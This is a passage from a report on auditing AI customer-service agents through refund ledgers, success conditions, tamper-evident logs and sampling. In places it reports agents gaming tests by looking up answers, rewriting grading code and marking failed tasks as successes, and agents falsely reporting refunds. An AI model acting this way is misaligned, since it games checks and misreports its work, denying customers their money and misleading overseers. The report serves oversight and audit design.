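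The violation rate also depends on which rules count. Sharma and colleagues found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores, or 83%. The most common by far was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbade but which rarely hurts anyone. *LEANGUARD* (2026) counted only tool calls that broke the benchmark's policy, and a judge found such calls in 9.7% of unguarded runs. The two studies used different models and denominators, but most of the gap probably comes from which violations they counted.

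### Can outcomes alone support trust?

A company that deploys an agent because of a high test score assumes that the score reflects ability, that the ability carries over to real work, and that the agent won't do anything harmful along the way. Kirgis and colleagues argue that each assumption can fail without changing the score. Agents have looked up test answers online. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a popular coding test. In a study of web agents, nearly 40% of successful tasks involved policy violations.

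The researchers' main case is the airline half of τ-bench. They searched the logs of 13 models for tasks that almost every agent failed or where stronger agents did relatively badly. Two language models then assessed the failed runs, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

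The researchers measured how often an agent succeeded at a task five times out of five. Removing the flawed tasks, which made up half the test, raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents were no better than before. The average rose mostly because the removed tasks had contributed almost no successes. The two averages imply that agents managed five straight successes on only about 1.6% of them, and those low scores reflected mistakes in the test. A separate review by Amazon researchers flagged 24 tasks, including 20 that the first researchers had also flagged, so a few of the flaws are debatable, but most of them probably aren't.

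The retailer's auditor can make the same kind of mistake. If one document allows returns for 30 days and another correctly allows 60, an audit based on the first will count correct refunds as errors. An expected answer can also be too narrow. In one of Cao's cases, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that couldn't be cancelled. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new flight, which she accepted. The benchmark's expected answer was an unchanged database, so the run passed only because the simulation stopped before the agent could book the flight.

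Kirgis and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that bad tests can be fixed by writing better ones. They reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. That seems right, but τ-bench isn't a good example, since its flaws are ordinary mistakes that more careful checking could have fixed. Their examples of agents rewriting the code that graded them are more convincing.

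Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent wins a test matters, not just whether it wins, because a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave later. This argument is weaker for an audit, which looks at work already done. If the customer has her $80 refund for the kettle, a strange sequence of steps doesn't change that. The steps matter to the auditor when they broke a rule that protects someone, or when the retailer wants to know whether next month's refunds will be right too.

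The remaining objection is that reading logs at scale is expensive and relies on language models that have weaknesses too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing extra test runs. The evidence on this is mixed. Their two judges found nearly all of the flawed tasks, but between a quarter and a third of the judges' flags were wrong. Advani found that judges reading traces were little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones.

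Judges do better when they have the right answer to compare with. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two judges who classified agents' behaviour reached an agreement score of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they compared the agents' answers with known correct ones, the score was 0.91. Kirgis and colleagues don't claim that logs are sufficient. For example, a log can't show that a refund failed a week after the log ended.

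### Which checks are worth paying for

The retailer should pay for the ledger check first because it finds most of the errors that cost money directly, including several that no trace could reveal. Software can do the comparing, so checking one more refund costs very little.

Reading traces by machine is also cheap. Sharma and colleagues' tool costs about 1.9 cents per trace, or $190 a month for the retailer's 10,000 tasks. The main expense is following up on the results. If the tool flagged 9.7% of tasks and a person spent five minutes on each, the follow-up would take 81 hours a month. If it flagged 83%, the follow-up would take almost 700 hours, much of it spent on agents that were too chatty.

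So the retailer should pick a few rules whose violation would do real harm but not show up in the ledger. An obvious one is checking the customer's identity before paying. Code can search every trace for that lookup without a language model. Better still, the refund tool could block payment until the lookup has happened, so the auditor would have fewer violations to find.

It is also worth having a person read the trace behind each ledger mismatch, because the ledger doesn't show whether the agent, the payment tool or the refund policy was at fault. There should be far fewer mismatches than flagged traces. Asking a small sample of customers whether their problem was solved also makes sense, since none of the retailer's records can reliably show that.

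For an agent that reviews documents, the retailer should reverse the order, starting with the traces and having a person redo a few of the reviews. The finished brief can look the same whether or not the agent opened the files.

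## Defining success and the population to be audited

The error rate an auditor gets from comparing tickets with a ledger depends on what the auditor counts as a correct refund, when they look for it, what they count as one error and which tasks they include. The auditor has to make these choices before opening the tickets or the ledger, because anyone who makes them after seeing the results can push the rate up or down. The retailer's managers also have to decide beforehand how many errors they would accept.

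### Writing the success condition

A success condition is a testable statement about the outcome. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines such conditions for agents working with unreliable software. In one task, an agent records an invoice and succeeds only if a row for the invoice exists with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists would also pass an entry the software had half written.

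A success condition can easily omit part of the task. In their other task, the agent has to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. Their success condition covers the account's status and activation time but not the message, although they counted duplicate actions separately. For the kettle, the condition "a refund exists for this order" would accept a payment of $8, or two payments of $80. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate on-screen controls, guards against this by listing, for each task, the nearly correct results that must not count as success.

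The retailer could start with these two conditions.

| | Refund paid | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Refunds for this request add up to what the retailer owed under the policy in force that day, and the money went to the original payment method and stayed there | The customer says the problem she wrote about is solved, and she has not raised it again through any channel |
| Allowed range | Two cents either way, for tax rounding | "Mostly solved" counts; a message that only says thanks is not a repeat contact |
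| Evidence | The payment company's records, exported by the finance team | A short survey, plus email, chat and phone records |
| Final check | 35 days after a card refund | 14 days after the money should have arrived |
| Unknown if | The refund is still pending | The customer doesn't answer and hasn't been in touch |

The allowed range matters because an exact match can fail correct work. Anthropic describes a test that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…".

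Whoever writes the condition should base it on the refund policy and the customer's message, before reading the trace. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026), which turns laboratory protocols into simulated tasks, uses a similar separation. One AI agent plans the actions and another writes the success conditions without seeing the plan, so the conditions reflect what the protocol requires.

The customer-service agent shouldn't see the condition either, but it should have the full refund policy, because Anthropic advises that everything a test checks should be clear from the task description. Hiding the auditor's query hardly matters for "refund paid", since the only honest way to pass is to pay the refund. It matters more for "problem solved", because an agent that knew silence counted as success could pass by making it tedious for customers to write back.

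Anthropic considers a test task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The auditor can check the draft success condition the same way, by having two colleagues separately apply it to 20 closed tasks. Any disagreement probably points to a gap in the wording or the policy, like the gaps behind many of τ-bench's flawed airline tasks.

Some tasks will have no clear verdict. Mansoor and colleagues let their checks return true, false or unknown, and an audit needs an "unknown" option too. When an auditor can't examine some items, the PCAOB says the auditor should look for other evidence if counting them all as wrong would change the conclusion. With 4 errors and 6 unknowns among 500 tasks, the error rate in the sample is between 0.8% and 2%. If the managers would accept at most 1%, the auditor has to look for other evidence on the unknowns.

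### When a convenient substitute misleads

Surveys are slow and many customers ignore them, so the managers will be tempted to replace "problem solved" with something their software already records. Research on coding agents shows that such a substitute can be very misleading.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives agents real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on their fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a review of 296 agent-written fixes by four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each fix. METR estimates that maintainers would turn down about half of the fixes that passed the tests. They rejected fixes for being badly written, breaking other code or not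 solving the original problem.

The maintainers' judgement was noisy too. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

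The exact numbers are dated because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to feedback, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of acceptable work. But the tests erred mostly by passing bad fixes, so a failure was much more reliable evidence than a pass. Maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

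Customer service has a similar substitute. Fin, an agent sold by the software company Intercom, usually costs $0.99 per "resolution". Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A conversation that a frustrated customer abandons therefore counts as a resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and transfers her to a person. With one setting on, a conversation also counts if the customer asks for a person but doesn't supply the further details Fin requests.

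Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on its user forum, points out that this misses someone who sends a separate email three days later. The definition is reasonable for billing because it is easy to apply and both sides can check it. As a success condition, it probably has the same weakness as the coding tests, since a customer's return is a bad sign but the lack of one is only weak evidence of success.

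The retailer can use human work as a baseline, as METR does, by sending the same survey to customers whom its staff served. If 80% of the staff's customers and 76% of the agent's say their problem was solved, the agent is doing 95% as well as the staff, and most of the dissatisfaction among its customers has a cause other than the agent.

### When to check

Checking too early can make a successful refund look missing. Mansoor and colleagues point out that many databases keep several copies of a record, and a copy may still show the old state just after a change.

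A refund that later fails can also look successful at first. The payment company Adyen initially replies to a refund request with only "received". According to Adyen's *Refund*, a later message marked "success: true" means the request passed Adyen's checks and went to the card network. The network can still reject it a few days later, though this is rare.

The auditor also needs to know what each status means. Adyen uses "reversed" when the money has come back to the merchant. Stripe uses "reversal" when a quick refund removes the original charge from the customer's statement, so the customer has the money but won't see a separate credit. A query that counted every reversal as a failure would work for Adyen but would count successful Stripe refunds as failures.

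Waiting too long causes different problems. If the kettle refund never went out, the customer may complain and a member of staff may pay her by hand. The ledger then shows $80 against the right order, which hides the agent's failure. The ledger's history would show who paid and when, but a customer asked two months later may not remember whether her problem was solved.

A workable rule is to wait only until the share of outcomes that will still change is at most a tenth of the tolerable error rate. If the managers will accept errors in 1% of tasks, no more than 0.1% of refunds, or 10 in 10,000, should change status after the check. The auditor can work out the delay for each payment method from the retailer's past refunds by counting the days until each failed refund came back.

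A new retailer without that history can use the payment company's maximum time limit. Stripe's 30-day limit for returning a failed refund suggests checking card refunds after about 35 days. Adyen says some payment methods take up to 40 business days to deliver the money, which suggests checking those refunds after about 60 calendar days.

If the agent never attempted a refund, the auditor can discover this without waiting five weeks, while the retailer still has time to pay. Under US rules published by the CFPB, the consumer-finance regulator, a seller that accepts a return on a credit-card purchase has 7 business days to send the credit. The card issuer then has 3 business days to apply it. A check on the third business day would leave the seller four more to send a missing credit on time. The auditor should record the error before anyone fixes it, or the audit will make the agent look better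 than it is.

### What to count as one error

Suppose the agent falsely reports 200 refunds in a month, each to a different customer. It makes four tool calls per task, and its 10,000 tasks come from 8,000 customers.

| Unit | Errors | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 200 missing or failed calls | 40,000 calls | 0.5% |
| Task | 200 tasks | 10,000 tasks | 2% |
| Customer | 200 customers | 8,000 customers | 2.5% |
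| Dollar, if the missing refunds average $50 | $10,000 | $2 million reported as refunded | 0.5% |
| Dollar, if they average $1,000 | $200,000 | $2 million reported as refunded | 10% |

The same failures can give a rate anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, depending on whether the auditor counts actions, tasks or customers. Counting actions lowers the rate, because every harmless lookup adds to the denominator. Counting customers usually raises it, because a customer with several tasks has more chances of encountering a failure. If each task has an independent 2% chance of failing, a customer with three tasks has a 5.9% chance of at least one failure.

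The PCAOB lets auditors measure departures from a control either as a rate or by the dollar value of the transactions. For the ledger question, the retailer should measure errors in both tasks and dollars, because 200 missing $1,000 refunds are a bigger problem than 200 missing $50 refunds. Overpayments shouldn't cancel underpayments, so if one customer gets $100 too much and another gets $100 too little, the total error is $200.

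When success means "problem solved", the best unit is one customer with one problem. If a customer writes three times about the same kettle before getting her refund, a count by task shows two failures and one success, although her one problem was eventually solved. Grouping messages by customer and problem also catches customers who give up on chat and send an email.

### Finding the tasks that are missing from the list

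The population is the full set of tasks about which the audit draws a conclusion. If the audit samples from the agent's own list of closed tasks, which is the obvious choice, it will miss any task that never reached that list, however large the sample.

Financial auditors call this problem the direction of testing. PCAOB's sampling standard says that confirming a company's recorded customer debts can't reveal unrecorded ones. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.) To find missing items, the auditor has to start from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded sales, the standard suggests checking whether each shipment in the shipping documents was recorded as a sale. To find unrecorded bills, it suggests looking at later cash payments.

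The retailer's auditor has several possible starting points.

| Start from | Then look for | Can find | Can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds in the ledger | A request that justifies each one | Refunds nobody was owed | Refunds never paid |
| Tasks the agent closed as refunded | A matching ledger entry | False successes | Refunds owed that the agent never claimed to pay |
| Returns scanned at the warehouse | A matching ledger entry | Refunds owed but never attempted | Refunds owed without a return |
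| Messages received by the email and chat services | A task on the agent's list | Runs that nobody logged | Problems that customers never raised |

Refunds owed but never attempted are easy to overlook because the agent may not have said anything false. It might tell a customer that her return is still in transit, close the ticket as "question answered" and never go back to it. An audit of tickets marked "refunded" would miss hers. The CFPB's deadline runs from the day the seller accepts the return, however the ticket is marked, so a list of accepted returns is a good list of refunds owed. The cracked kettle may never be returned, so the auditor also needs to read a sample of customers' original messages and decide which called for a refund.

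Runs can be missing from the trace store even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, part of a widely used open standard for recording what software does, lets developers save money and storage by keeping only a sample of traces. This sampling can happen before a trace is created. A run that crashes before its first log entry would also be missing.

To show that the task list is complete, the auditor needs a second list that the agent doesn't write. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to test the completeness of information that a company produces, or the controls over it. It also treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone. For the retailer, that source could be the outside companies that run its email and chat services.

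Suppose their records show 10,450 conversations routed to the agent during the month, while the agent's list has 10,000 tasks. Staff took over 330 of the 450 unlisted conversations, and 80 were spam or repeat messages about an open task, which leaves 40 unexplained. If the auditor counts all 40 as errors until someone explains them, the error count rises from 200 known false successes in 10,000 tasks to 240 errors in 10,040, and the error rate rises from 2% to 2.4%.

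The comparison has to match individual conversation numbers, because 40 missing conversations and 40 duplicates would leave the totals equal. Both lists should also assign conversations to a month by arrival date. Otherwise, a conversation that arrives on the 31st and closes on the 1st may be left out of both months' audits.

A second check is whether each refund that the payment company processed under the agent's login belongs to a task on the list. A refund without a task means the agent did something nobody recorded, which is more worrying than a lost email.

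### How much error to accept

The tolerable error rate is the highest rate at which the managers would still accept the agent's work. The PCAOB gives 5% or less as a reasonable figure when an auditor relies heavily on a control, and 10% or more when other evidence backs it up. These rates apply to departures from procedure, such as a missing approval, which don't always lead to a wrong payment. They are too high for refunds, because a 5% error rate could leave 500 customers a month without their money, about $100,000 in total.

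It is better to start from the cost of an error:

tolerable error rate = acceptable monthly loss ÷ (tasks per month × cost per error)

The acceptable loss depends on what it would cost to have a person check the agent's work. Approving every refund by hand would take 167 hours a month, or roughly $5,000 at $30 an hour. Even an approver who caught every mistake would be worth paying for only if the mistakes cost more than that. If each missing refund costs the retailer $50 in staff time and lost business, the break-even point is 100 errors a month, which is 1% of tasks.

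This calculation leaves out the customer's loss. A missing $200 refund costs her $200, and the retailer keeps the money, so the error can look like a profit on the retailer's books. The retailer has no right to that money and shouldn't count it as a saving. Including the customer's loss raises the cost to $250 per error and lowers the tolerable rate to 0.2%, or 20 tasks a month.

An average also hides the largest refunds. A single wrong payment of $5,000 would use up the month's allowance, so the auditor should check every refund of that size. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to examine items individually when sampling would leave too great a risk of missing an error in them.

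"Problem solved" needs its own tolerable rate of failure, and the staff's results are a fairer guide than a dollar figure. If 20% of the customers served by staff say their problem wasn't solved, a limit of 1% for the agent would be unrealistic. The managers might accept 25% from an agent that costs much less, as long as they decide that before the survey results arrive.

Testing a stricter limit also requires checking more tasks. Even if the auditor finds no errors, supporting a limit of 0.2% takes about five times as many checked tasks as supporting a limit of 1%.

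## What must be logged

If the auditor finds no $80 refund for the kettle in the ledger, the retailer will want to know why. A log that contains only the line "refund tool called" won't help much. The agent may have entered the wrong order number, or the payment service may have returned an error that the agent ignored. Nobody can recover those details a month later, so before the agent starts work, the retailer has to decide what to record.

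### A record of one refund

The simplest way to choose the fields is to list the questions an auditor will ask and record whatever answers them.

| Auditor's question | What to record | For the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Which job was this? | Task, run and conversation identifiers, with times | Task 48213, run 2 (run 1 timed out) |
| Who allowed it? | The person or rule that delegated the work, its limits, and each approval with a count of its uses | Refund rule: up to $500 without approval |
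| Which agent did it? | Versions of the agent, prompt and tools; model requested and model that answered | Agent 3.2, prompt 17 |
| What did it see? | Instructions, messages, policy text and data, as the model received them | Customer's email, refund policy, order details |
| What did it do? | Every tool call with its exact arguments, including failed attempts | Refund $80.00 on order 5512 to the original card |
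| What came back? | The tool's full, unedited reply | "Pending", refund number R901 |
| What changed? | The affected record before and after | Refunded on this order: $0, then $80 |
| Which ledger entry is it? | A key that appears in both the log and the ledger | R901 |
| What did it report? | The final message and the ticket status | "Your $80 refund is on its way" |
| Which other agents helped? | Links to sub-agents' runs, with the task each received and the result it returned | Run 2a, which checked the return policy |

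Software often shortens a payment service's reply before passing it to the agent, so "pending" may reach the agent as "ok". If the log has both the original reply and the shortened one, the auditor can see whether the agent misread the reply or received an inaccurate version of it.

The "before" and "after" values should come straight from the ledger, because values the agent supplies are just part of its report. The auditor still has to read the ledger again once the payment has had time to settle.

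The shared key works best if the retailer creates it before the call and sends it with the refund request. Otherwise, if the connection drops before the reply arrives, the ledger may contain a refund whose number isn't in the log. The amount and date aren't a good substitute, because the retailer may pay several $80 refunds in a day.

A model name can be too vague to identify the version that ran. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for naming the fields in agent logs, has one field for the model requested (such as "gpt-4") and another for the model that generated the response (such as "gpt-4-0613"). A retailer that logs only the requested name can't tell whether its error rate rose because the provider switched versions.

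Counting how many times an agent uses each approval catches duplicate payments. Suppose a supervisor approves a $900 refund, and the agent pays it, crashes, restarts and pays it again under the same approval. Each payment looks authorised on its own, and only the count shows that the agent used one approval twice.

### Five tests of a log

In "Auditable Agents", Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach. They argue that a sound verdict has five parts, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

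| Dimension | Measured by | How the retailer's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of required fields that survive for each | It shows a refund call but no amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the log, including retries, approvals and handoffs | It omits a first attempt that a rule blocked |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the log | It has no field for the customer's identity check |
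| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain from the user to the tool | It names the sub-agent that paid, but not the agent that gave the order |
| Evidence integrity | Level 0 (no protection), 1 (append-only), 2 (linked by hashes) or 3 (digitally signed) | Somebody could change $800 to $80 without leaving a sign |

A policy check can have three results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the log has too little information to tell. One missing field can put a whole class of cases in the third group, however many events the log contains. For example, if the log omits approvals, the auditor can't tell whether any refund over $500 complied with the rule "refunds over $500 need approval."

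Blank fields are also ambiguous, a problem the researchers leave open. A run with no approval in its log may not have needed one, or the software may have failed to record it. The researchers suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The retailer could also log "no approval required" instead of leaving the field empty.

The framework covers only rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes a rule such as "don't reveal anything that could identify the customer". It leaves each company to choose its own passing scores. For refunds, the retailer should probably require 100% of payment calls to be in the log, since ordinary code can record every one.

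Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools. They scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These problems are worrying, but they are weak evidence about logging, because an insecure system can still keep good records. The researchers call the evidence indirect.

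The second set is more useful. The researchers put a checkpoint called Aegis between the agent and its tools. Aegis inspected each call before it ran, then wrote a signed record of the arguments, the result and the decision. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when the model takes seconds to answer. Aegis stopped all 48 of the researchers' prepared attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 40,000 calls a month would trigger 480 false alarms. The retailer could use such a checkpoint mainly to record calls and have it block only the few that would be dangerous.

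In the third experiment, the researchers tried to identify which agent had written each part of a shared text after the logs were gone. They had hidden a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. With teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, it named the right agent only 22–24% of the time. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, but the competing methods scored below 5%, so the measure may be stricter than it sounds. The method works on text that agents wrote, so it can't recover a lost reply from a payment service.

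The researchers haven't yet used all five measures to audit a working system from start to finish. Their framework is best read as a good checklist, with some evidence that logging adds little overhead.

### What happens between tool calls

A language model receives only the text that other software assembles for it. This software, called the *harness*, also runs tools, shortens long conversations, saves notes for later sessions and passes tasks to sub-agents. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that many failures start when the harness moves information in these ways, and that current traces mostly leave these moves out.

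Suppose a customer begins a chat by saying she doesn't want store credit. Forty messages later, the harness replaces the early part of the chat with a summary that leaves this out, and the agent issues store credit. The log of tool calls shows an ordinary, successful call. The auditor needs the conversation as it was before and after the summary to find the cause.

Such losses seem to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite one test in which automatic summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. In another, when software merged an agent's stored notes, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model dropped the limits that the original source had placed on the notes' use. A step can also affect later decisions after it is undone. In 25 of 63 cases, data left on the model's server after an abandoned attempt changed a later decision, even though the request no longer contained the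 abandoned text.

Other researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker and found that more basic information was also missing. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, which is partly why the checker flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a short record at each of eight kinds of transfer, such as reading a web page, summarising a chat or calling a tool. The record identifies the input and output, where the content came from, who acted, and under what approval. They tested the idea on 240 runs, half of which contained planted faults.

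| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The researchers designed the records around certain kinds of failure and then tested them by planting failures of the same kinds, so the share of faults traced to the right step would almost certainly be lower than 98% in a real system. The comparison between record fields is more informative. Removing the links that show where each piece of content came from reduced that share from 98.3% to 48.3%.

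The records take little space or time, averaging 524 bytes and well under a tenth of a millisecond each. If the retailer's agent wrote 20 per task, a month's records would take up about 100 megabytes, not counting the full messages. The researchers suggest logging tool calls and approvals first, then the sources of content, then summaries and memory. For short refund conversations, the first step probably covers most of what matters.

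### What the tracing tools record

The first tools for recording agent runs came from software debugging. LangSmith, Langfuse and AgentOps show developers a run as a sequence of model calls and tool calls, with the time and cost of each. They were built to help developers find out why an agent was slow or gave a strange answer.

Langfuse traces model calls, tool runs and agent steps, and adds evaluations by language models, according to Respan, another vendor. A model that reads only the trace can't confirm outcomes outside it, such as whether a payment arrived. Langfuse is still open source. ClickHouse, a database company, bought it in January 2026, and in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse* (2026), Clemens, Marc and Max promise to keep it open source.

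OpenTelemetry's conventions are meant to make different tools use the same field names. As of April 2026, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treated the arguments and results of tool calls as optional. By default, software following the conventions doesn't record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they can be large and sensitive. A retailer that turned on tracing and kept the default settings might learn that a refund tool ran at 10:42 without an error, but it wouldn't learn the amount or the order number.

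Even with all logging switched on, the tool-call record includes a tool's result only if the call succeeds. A failed call gets an error type, such as "timeout". The record also has no field for the state of the ledger before and after the call, so the retailer would have to add its own.

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate location in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they had no official release as of August 21. They are worth using anyway because common names make it easier to switch tools later, but the retailer should record which version each log follows.

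Docent and Inspect Scout help people search large collections of finished traces, using language models to find behaviour that a reviewer describes. Docent comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Inspect Scout works with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. A reviewer could use either to look for runs in which the agent skipped an identity check, but neither can find a failed bank transfer that the trace doesn't record.

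The retailer can close much of this gap itself. Once a refund has had time to settle, a small program can look up its number in the payment company's records and attach the final status to the trace. The developer's tool then shows the outcome next to the call.

### Protecting the log from changes

Agents have marked failed tasks as successes in databases they could edit, and some have rewritten the code that graded them, so the log should be kept where the agent can't change it. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write each record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

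Some people can still change the log, such as the retailer's own engineers or the company that sold it the agent. A *hash chain* makes their changes visible. It gives each entry a hash, which is a short fingerprint that software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

In a toy version with three refunds, each fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the refund in dollars and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

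| Entry | Refund | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 1 becomes $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 080 | 800 |
| 2 | $35 | 595 | 635 |
| 3 | $120 | 285 | 565 |

Suppose somebody changes the first refund to $800 to cover up an overpayment. The file still lists its fingerprint as 080, but the calculation now gives 800, so the check fails. If they correct that fingerprint, the second entry fails instead, and correcting the second makes the third fail. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since a refund of $1,080 has the same fingerprint as one of $80. Real systems normally use SHA-256, a function for which no published method can find a second text with the same fingerprint in any practical amount of time.

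Someone who controls the whole file can recalculate every fingerprint, and the new chain of 800, 635 and 565 would pass the check. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source logging tool with this weakness and the usual remedy, an outside witness that stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. If the witness has stored "3 entries, 285", a chain ending in 565 can't be the original, and deleting the third entry would also be detected.

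The witness must be independent of whoever runs the log, and it protects only the entries that existed when it last checked the log. If it checks once a day, in the evening, someone can alter an entry made that morning before the check.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the payment tool wrongly returned "success", the chain preserves the false reply. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged, because an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the fingerprints. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged actions as an unsolved problem because an attacker might steer an agent towards a route that the harness doesn't record.

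The payment company's ledger is an outside record of the retailer's refunds, so an unlogged payment will still appear there. Approvals and identity checks have no second record, so a witness is more useful for them. For an internal audit, an append-only store with restricted access may be enough. If an outside vendor runs the agent and might have to compensate the retailer for its mistakes, signed records and an independent witness are worth the trouble.

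### Sampling can discard the evidence

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues that a company doesn't need to keep every trace if most requests succeed quickly and without errors. That makes sense for a website, where the software can usually tell whether a page loaded. But an agent's auditor is still trying to find out whether the request succeeded.

The cheapest way to sample traces is to decide at the start of each run whether to record it, which the monitoring company Honeycomb calls *head sampling*. If the retailer keeps 10% of its traces and has 200 false successes in a month, it will have traces for about 20 of them. The auditor could still find the other 180 or so in the ledger, but would have no traces to explain them.

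*Tail sampling* delays the decision to keep a run until more of it is available. A company can then keep every run that was slow or ended in an error, plus a few of the others. This is better for finding crashes, but a false success usually ends on time and without an error, so the filter is no more likely to keep it than a real success.

MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* says that it can be worth recording all or nearly all agent calls, partly because the same request may not produce the same output again. Cost is no obstacle at the retailer's size, because even at 100 kilobytes of text per task, 10,000 tasks a month take up one gigabyte.

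A company with millions of tasks could keep a short record of every one (the amount, the shared key, the approval and the agent's final claim) and save full conversations only for a sample. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for something like this. They recommend that busy live systems store content separately and upload it even when the sampling rule drops the trace. But they don't yet define a common way to link the trace to the stored content.

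### Retention, privacy and the law

The retailer has to keep its logs at least until the last check on a refund, which may come 60 days after the payment. Customers may complain later, and the auditor needs time to investigate, so six months is a safer minimum.

Keeping everything for longer puts privacy at greater risk, because customers include all sorts of private information in their messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. They name some possible remedies but don't show which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

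Halo-record stores hashes of the agent's inputs with a redacted summary, and never the raw values. This helps protect privacy but makes auditing harder, because an auditor can use a hash to confirm a suspected amount but can't read the amount from it. An ordinary hash also hides small numbers poorly, since a computer can quickly try all 100,000 possible refunds between one cent and $1,000.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashing identifiers with a secret key to prevent this kind of guessing, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. The retailer could then delete a customer's messages after six months without breaking the chain, since the chain contains only the messages' fingerprints. The retailer should keep the amount, date and refund number readable, because its payment ledger has to contain them anyway.

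The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and supervise its operation. Article 19 requires companies that provide these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 (European Commission) requires the same of companies that use them. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

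These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, and the text from the Council of the European Union gives the new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |

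A system put on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest.

A refund agent probably isn't high-risk. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses, and refunding $80 for a kettle doesn't resemble any of them. The agent would probably be high-risk if the retailer let it decide which customers could buy on credit.

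A high-risk AI system can comply with the EU AI Act and still produce logs that an auditor can't use. The Act sets purposes for the logs but no general format or list of fields, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A company could plausibly satisfy the Act with logs that contain no key linking them to the matching entries in its ledger.

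## Matching reports, logs and records

*Reconciliation* means matching two independent records item by item and explaining every difference. Accountants do this when they check a company's books against its bank statement. If an agent's log and the payment ledger share a key, an auditor can likewise go through a month of refunds and find every one that appears in only one of the two.

### Bank statements and supplier invoices

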